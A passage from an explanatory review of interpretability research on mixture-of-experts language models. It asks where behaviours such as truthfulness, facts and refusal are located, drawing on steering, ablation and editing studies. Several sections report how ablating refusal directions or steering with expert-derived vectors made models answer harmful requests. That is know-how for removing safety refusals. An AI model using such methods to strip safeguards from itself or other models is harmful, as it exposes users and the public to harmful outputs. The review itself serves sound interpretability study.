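In the example, $v'$ is (0, 0, 1.5). The router's scores stay at 2.0 and 1.8, so the first expert still runs, and it receives the part of the formality vector that doesn't affect those scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, so the projection removes at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream. A random vector would lose at most about 6% of its squared length, but a vector for a real behaviour could lose more.

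Even if the router in the edited layer is protected, the edit changes what later layers compute and so reaches their routers too. At selected later layers, the method compares the activation with one from an unsteered run and keeps only the part of the difference that doesn't affect the router's output there. This requires a second forward pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested six MoE models. The table gives averages, in percent, for RepE, an earlier general-purpose steering method, and for two versions of RARE. One version uses the ordinary difference in means, and the other adjusts that difference for how widely the activations vary within each set of examples.

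| Test | No steering | RepE | RARE, difference in means | RARE, adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the true answer (TruthfulQA) | 41.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 58.6 |
| Prefers a newly inserted fact | 16.8 | 28.8 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| Keeps a neighbouring fact | 85.0 | 68.8 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Most of the gain in truthfulness comes with the adjusted difference. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the adjusted difference without the projection, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to not affecting the router.

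Steering also reduced general ability. In a separate test on compliance with harmful requests, average MMLU accuracy fell from 77.8% to 67.8% with RARE, 65.7% with RepE and 64.5% with SteerMoE, Fayyaz and colleagues' method of switching experts. RARE also changed the target behaviour the most, so it had the best trade-off on average, but its 10-point loss is still large.

The factual edits had a much stronger effect and did much more damage. For an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a neighbouring fact would be that the Louvre is in Paris. The models preferred the correct version of such facts 85% of the time before steering, but only 23% of the time after steering with the more effective version of RARE.

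## What do these interventions show about where behaviours are stored?

Successfully editing a fact or behaviour doesn't necessarily show that it has its own place in the network, though many researchers treat it as evidence that it does. If each fact or behaviour had its own place, a researcher could edit that place and leave the rest alone, but steering a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also damaged what it wrote about the Louvre.

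### Needed, sufficient or special

Switching off a part of a model tests whether a behaviour needs that part, and forcing it on tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A random control tests whether any other part would have had the same effect.

Suppose a model answers in French whenever a "French" signal in the residual stream reaches a threshold. Three experts each add 1 to the signal on French prompts and 0 on English prompts, and no other part of the model adds to it. The table shows the result of switching off one expert on a French prompt, and of making one expert add 1 on an English prompt.

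| Threshold | One expert off, French prompt | One expert forced on, English prompt | Apparent role of each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal 2, answers in French | Signal 1, answers in French | Sufficient but not needed |
| 2 | Signal 2, answers in French | Signal 1, answers in English | Neither |
| 3 | Signal 2, answers in English | Signal 1, answers in English | Needed but not sufficient |

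The experts do the same thing in every row, and only the threshold, which depends on later layers, differs. With a threshold of 2, someone who tested the experts one at a time would conclude that none of them was involved in producing French. Self-repair can hide a part's contribution in a similar way.

Positive results can also be misleading. Switching off an expert that helps the model recognise French prompts would stop the French answers, so the expert would appear necessary even if it played no part in writing French. Forcing an expert on for tokens it doesn't usually process may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

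Comparing the chosen expert with random ones doesn't solve these problems. Switching off an expert that recognises French prompts would affect the model's French much more than switching off random experts, because most experts have nothing to do with French. The comparison can show that the choice of expert matters, but not what the chosen expert contributes.

### When random heads work just as well

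The quality of the edits can also affect whether a selected part beats a random one. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) revisited the experiment in which Li and colleagues made Alpaca more truthful by steering selected attention heads. They chose the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. With ordinary difference-in-means vectors, these heads clearly beat 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which hardly affected truthfulness.

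Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best possible edit for each set of heads. With trained edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to matching an edit trained across all the heads. This weakens the earlier result, which would usually count as good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

Five of 24 random heads, each tried alone, did as well as the full set, though none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones. Since several single heads work equally well, none of them can be the only place where the model stores truthfulness.

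The first comparison favoured the selected heads because it used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. A head that barely separates true from false gives a noisy vector, so steering with that vector has little effect, but a better vector may work on the same head.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence about where a behaviour is stored. They tested only one behaviour in one small, old model. Their edit is also very flexible, and it is less local than it sounds because it writes through a single head but sets its strength by reading all 32 heads in the layer. Still, their conclusion is plausible because every head adds to the same residual stream, so a good enough vector could change a behaviour from many places, including some that normally have no part in it.

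### Finding a fact and changing it

In an older study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found the same gap between locating something and controlling it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then tried to overwrite each one by changing the weights of a single feed-forward layer. Unlike steering, these edits are permanent.

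Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model can no longer complete the sentence. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, that would recover 0.499 of the 0.922 lost, an effect of 0.54.

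Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, the default for the editing method, the tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation with the success of the edit (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

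Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. On average they achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

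One possible explanation is that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so others can outweigh one layer's contribution. If layer 17 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that leads the model to add 8 to the score for "Rome" will make it answer "Rome", even though layer 17 still adds 5 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, editing can show that the best place to intervene is different from where tracing finds the model carrying the information.

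### The case for a few experts

Dahlke and colleagues found that switching off ten of DeepSeek-R1's 14,848 routed experts reduced refusals far more than switching off ten random ones. They conclude that mechanisms like refusal are located "at least partially" in a small number of experts rather than spread throughout the weights.

The words "at least partially" matter because about half or more of the refusals remained after these experts were switched off. The rest of the model can therefore produce refusals without them.

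The ten experts are 0.07% of the total, but this makes the effect look more concentrated than it is, because R1 runs only 464 routed experts on each token, eight in each of 58 layers. If all ten are running, they make up 2.2% of the routed experts used on that token, which is still a small share for such a large effect.

The number of refusals that disappear also doesn't measure how much of the mechanism is in the ten experts. Suppose R1 refuses when a refusal signal reaches 9, and on some question the signal is 10, with 1.5 coming from the ten experts. Without them the signal falls to 8.5 and the model answers, although 85% of the signal is still there. On a question with a signal of 14, R1 would still refuse after losing the same 1.5. The experiment is good evidence that these experts contribute more than their share to refusals on sensitive topics, but it doesn't show what else produces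 them.

### How much refusal comes from the experts?

In June 2026, Marbut and colleagues tried to isolate the experts' contribution. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, each with no system prompt, with a short safety instruction and with a longer one.

An ordinary steering vector comes from the whole residual stream after a layer, so it combines the outputs of the experts, the attention heads and all earlier layers. The team compared such vectors with ones computed from a single expert's output, counting how many of 100 harmful requests the steered model answered.

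With the vector from the full layer, the models answered 66% to 94% of the requests, depending on the model and system prompt. A vector from one expert achieved 78% of this rate on average when the team could choose from any layer among the experts that the router used differently on harmful and harmless prompts. When the expert had to come from the location that worked best for the full vector, it averaged 54% of the full vector's rate. Marbut and colleagues infer that the easiest layer to steer as a whole need not contain the easiest expert to steer, and that refusal depends on several layers.

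However, their percentages compare the rates of answering, not the increases that steering caused. Without a system prompt, OLMoE answered 64% of the requests unsteered and 90% with the full vector, so by this measure the unsteered model would already show 71% of the full vector's effect. The table therefore also gives the averages after subtracting the unsteered rate from both rates.

| Model | Any layer, as published | Any layer, unsteered rate subtracted | Same location as full vector, as published | Same location, unsteered rate subtracted |
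|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 74% | 46% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% | 68% | 20% | −4% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 89% | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Average | 78% | 73% | 54% | 45% |

The average for the fixed location describes none of the models well, because one expert had almost the full effect in OLMoE, about half in GPT-OSS and none in Mixtral.

The result "none" needs qualifying, because a vector can apparently disrupt refusal without producing an answer, and the published measure counts this as failure. In Mixtral, the single-expert vector at this location reduced refusals from 80% to 48%, but most of the lost refusals became responses that neither refused nor answered, such as incoherent or evasive text. In GPT-OSS, only 3% of responses were refusals, while 59% neither refused nor answered.

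The percentages also can't be read as each expert's share of refusal, because two experts could each recover 78% of the effect. When the team combined vectors from two experts in GPT-OSS, the effect almost disappeared, and they suspect this was because they combined the vectors too crudely. Searching all layers also gives more candidates than searching one location, and the best of many candidates will tend to score higher even if refusal is no stronger in its layer.

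### Do the router's choices reveal the right experts?

Marbut and colleagues also tested whether experts that the router used either more or less often on harmful prompts gave better steering vectors than random experts from the rest of the model. In GPT-OSS with no system prompt, vectors from the selected experts led the model to answer 32% of requests on average, compared with 12% for vectors from random experts. The selected experts had no significant advantage in the other two models. In Mixtral with the short safety instruction, the random experts did better, at 21% against 4%.

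One possible reason is that the router spreads its probability widely. In GPT-OSS, the four experts that run on each token get 15% of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5% if the router treated all 32 experts equally. The top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The team counted only the top expert for each token, so their map of "safety experts" left out three others that contributed almost as much. But GPT-OSS is the one model in which the map helped, so spread-out routing can't be the whole explanation.

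Another possible reason, which the team suggests based on 2025 work by Lai and colleagues, is that some experts detect harmful requests while others produce the refusal. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts would mostly find the detectors, but the best steering vectors might come from the experts that produce the refusal. This is plausible and matches the distinction between features that detect patterns in a text and features that affect the output. One could test it by comparing equally harmful prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

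They also propose that attention heads carry the refusals prompted by the system message, which the heads can access from later tokens, while feed-forward layers carry refusals learned in training. Their evidence is that the expert-level vectors at the fixed location recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt but only about half with one.

That drop comes partly from how it was measured, because the models answered more requests without steering when they had no system prompt. After subtracting the unsteered rates, recovery falls only from about 55% to about 42%. Nearly all the evidence also comes from GPT-OSS and Mixtral, since a system prompt made little difference in OLMoE. A direct test would compute vectors from the attention output alone, as the team suggests.

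These findings are compatible with the R1 result. Dahlke and colleagues removed experts' contributions, whereas Marbut and colleagues used experts as a source of vectors. An expert could be important for detecting a sensitive question but provide a poor vector for changing the response. R1 also has far more experts per layer than any of these three models.

### One refusal direction or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal, because adding it made models refuse and removing it stopped them from refusing. Later work confirms that one direction can have this effect, but not that it is the only one that can.

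Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions instead of taking a difference between averages. They looked for a direction that steadily increases refusal as one adds more of it, and that affects only refusals when one removes it. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. If $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are directions at right angles to each other, the cone contains every combination

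$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. For example, if $b_1$ and $b_2$ span a cone, then $0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2$ also controls refusal, as do infinitely many other mixtures. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of one direction would work against the others.

Two directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other unaffected throughout the model. They report that several refusal directions meet this standard.

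Their results also suggest that the difference in means contains more than refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points, while ablating a trained direction lowered it by 4.4. However, as with Wang and Veitch's trained edits, training selects for directions that control refusal, so it may find ones that the model rarely uses when it refuses on its own.

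Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, avoid this problem by using averages again. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of prompts that a model should decline or can't properly answer. Some prompts were unsafe, while others were too incomplete to answer, asked for something beyond the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person with a body.

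In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of the 11 directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The refusals differed mainly in style. Some directions led the model to cite a policy, and others led it to ask for missing information.

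Ablating a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Ablating the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and personal requests. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly.

A shared component could explain both results. Suppose the directions for two kinds of refusal are

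$$r_1 = \frac{c + s_1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{c + s_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $c$ is common to both, $s_1$ and $s_2$ each belong to one kind, and all three have length one and lie at right angles. The cosine similarity of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is then 0.5, within the usual range. Adding $10r_1$ or $10r_2$ moves the activation by 7.1 along $c$, so both increase refusal equally, and they differ only in what else they add.

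Ablating $r_1$ from an activation of $10r_2$ removes $5r_1$, which leaves 3.5 of the original 7.1 along $c$ and all 7.1 along $s_2$. The second kind of refusal loses some of its signal but may well still occur. Joad and colleagues report a similar structure in sparse autoencoder features, with a core that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features for particular kinds. The similarity of their steering results across directions is slightly less surprising than it sounds, because at high strengths the model refused almost everything whichever direction they used.

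### How one direction can have many sources

The evidence for a direction and the evidence for many contributing parts don't conflict, because the residual stream is a sum. If $o_j$ is the output of component $j$, the difference in means at a layer is

$$\bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-} = \sum_j \big(\bar{o}_j^{+} - \bar{o}_j^{-}\big),$$

where the sum runs over every component up to that layer, along with the token's starting vector. One vector on the left can come from one component on the right or from hundreds.

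The table shows one way three sources could add up to the formality vector (2, 1, 2) from the earlier example. The last column gives each source's contribution along that direction, as a projection onto the unit vector (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

| Source | Difference between its averages on formal and informal texts | Contribution to formality |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Attention heads in this layer | (1, 0, 1) | 1.33 |
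| One expert in this layer | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| Total | (2, 1, 2) | 3.00 |

None of the three sources points in the formality direction. Adding or removing (2, 1, 2) gives complete control over formality, while switching off the expert lowers it from 3 to 2.33. Arditi and colleagues' claim concerns the total, whereas the claim about R1's experts concerns the sources. Finding a single direction shows that later layers respond to a particular combined signal, but not which parts of the model produce it.

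### Experts that are active and experts that matter

Researchers often look for the source of a behaviour by checking which experts are activated most during it. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often an expert is activated from how much influence it has. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on emotion classification, general knowledge and school mathematics.

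Their "domain experts" are those that the router selects often and confidently in one domain. If $A$ is the share of a domain's inputs on which an expert runs, and $H$ measures how uncertain the router is about it, the score is

$$S = (1 - H)\,A.$$

An expert that runs on 60% of mathematics inputs with an uncertainty of 0.3 scores (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. "Driver experts" are those for which a small change in router score most affects the model's predictions. The two groups can overlap.

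Most active experts were neither domain experts nor driver experts. The share of tokens that went to driver experts peaked around the middle layers, fell, and rose again near the end. Raising the router's scores for domain experts increased accuracy by 2.08% on average, and doing so for driver experts increased it by 3.00%.

Lowering the scores did more damage. On emotion classification, lowering the domain experts' scores reduced DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%, and lowering the driver experts' scores reduced it to 51.5%. Hu and colleagues describe the driver experts as having the greater effect, but in Mixtral, accuracy fell further when the domain experts' scores were lowered (from 51.4% to 43.1%) than when the driver experts' scores were lowered (to 44.1%).

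These results support the idea that a minority of experts has unusual influence, but the measure used to identify driver experts is broad. It counts any change in the predictions, so an expert that helps with grammar everywhere could score as highly as one that does arithmetic. The evidence for specialisation in Mixtral is also confusing, because the paper defines a high score as a preference for a domain but then cites Mixtral's low scores as a sign of specialisation.

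Wang and colleagues provide an even clearer example of experts that are active during a behaviour without controlling it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a simple classifier could identify the kind of reasoning a token belonged to, such as planning or reflection, from the router's scores in nine layers. It did as well as a classifier that read the residual stream at the best single layer (0.659 against 0.658 on a scale where 1 is perfect). At one layer, six of the ten experts most closely associated with reflection were the same across six datasets covering subjects from mathematics to common sense.

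The location of information about reflection is very stable. Yet switching off reflection experts did not stop the model from re-checking its answers, while switching off planning experts made it re-check less. Wang and colleagues point out that an expert's association with a behaviour does not show that the expert controls it.

### Local, distributed or uneven?

These interventions suggest that a behaviour is not stored in one small place. If it were, switching off that place should end the behaviour, but R1 kept about half or more of its refusals without the ten experts. Edits elsewhere should also fail, but edits to several unrelated heads could make Alpaca truthful.

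The parts of a model also don't contribute equally to a behaviour. Random parts mattered less than selected ones, both for refusals in R1 and for the length of reasoning. For reasoning length, random edits usually had the opposite effect from selected ones.

These results best fit an uneven distribution, in which many components contribute to a behaviour like refusal but a few contribute far more than most. The degree of concentration differs between models. Marbut and colleagues reach the same conclusion about refusal, and their best evidence is probably the contrast between OLMoE and Mixtral. But "uneven" is a loose description, since it covers everything between full concentration and an even spread.

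Researchers could give a more useful, numerical answer by measuring how much each component adds along a behaviour's direction, ranking the components, and counting how many it takes to reach half of the total. Refusal in R1 could reasonably be called local if ten experts supplied half of its signal, but not if it took a thousand. Researchers would then have to switch off the top components together and compare the result with switching off matched random sets, because a component that adds a lot along a direction may still have little effect on the output.

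Different steps of a behaviour may also depend on different parts of the model. A model has to recognise a request, combine it with any instructions in the system prompt, choose a response and write it. Recognising a sensitive topic could depend on a few experts even if the decision to refuse depends on signals from dozens of layers. The word "stored" fits a fact, which stays in the weights between conversations, better than it fits a refusal, which the model computes each time.
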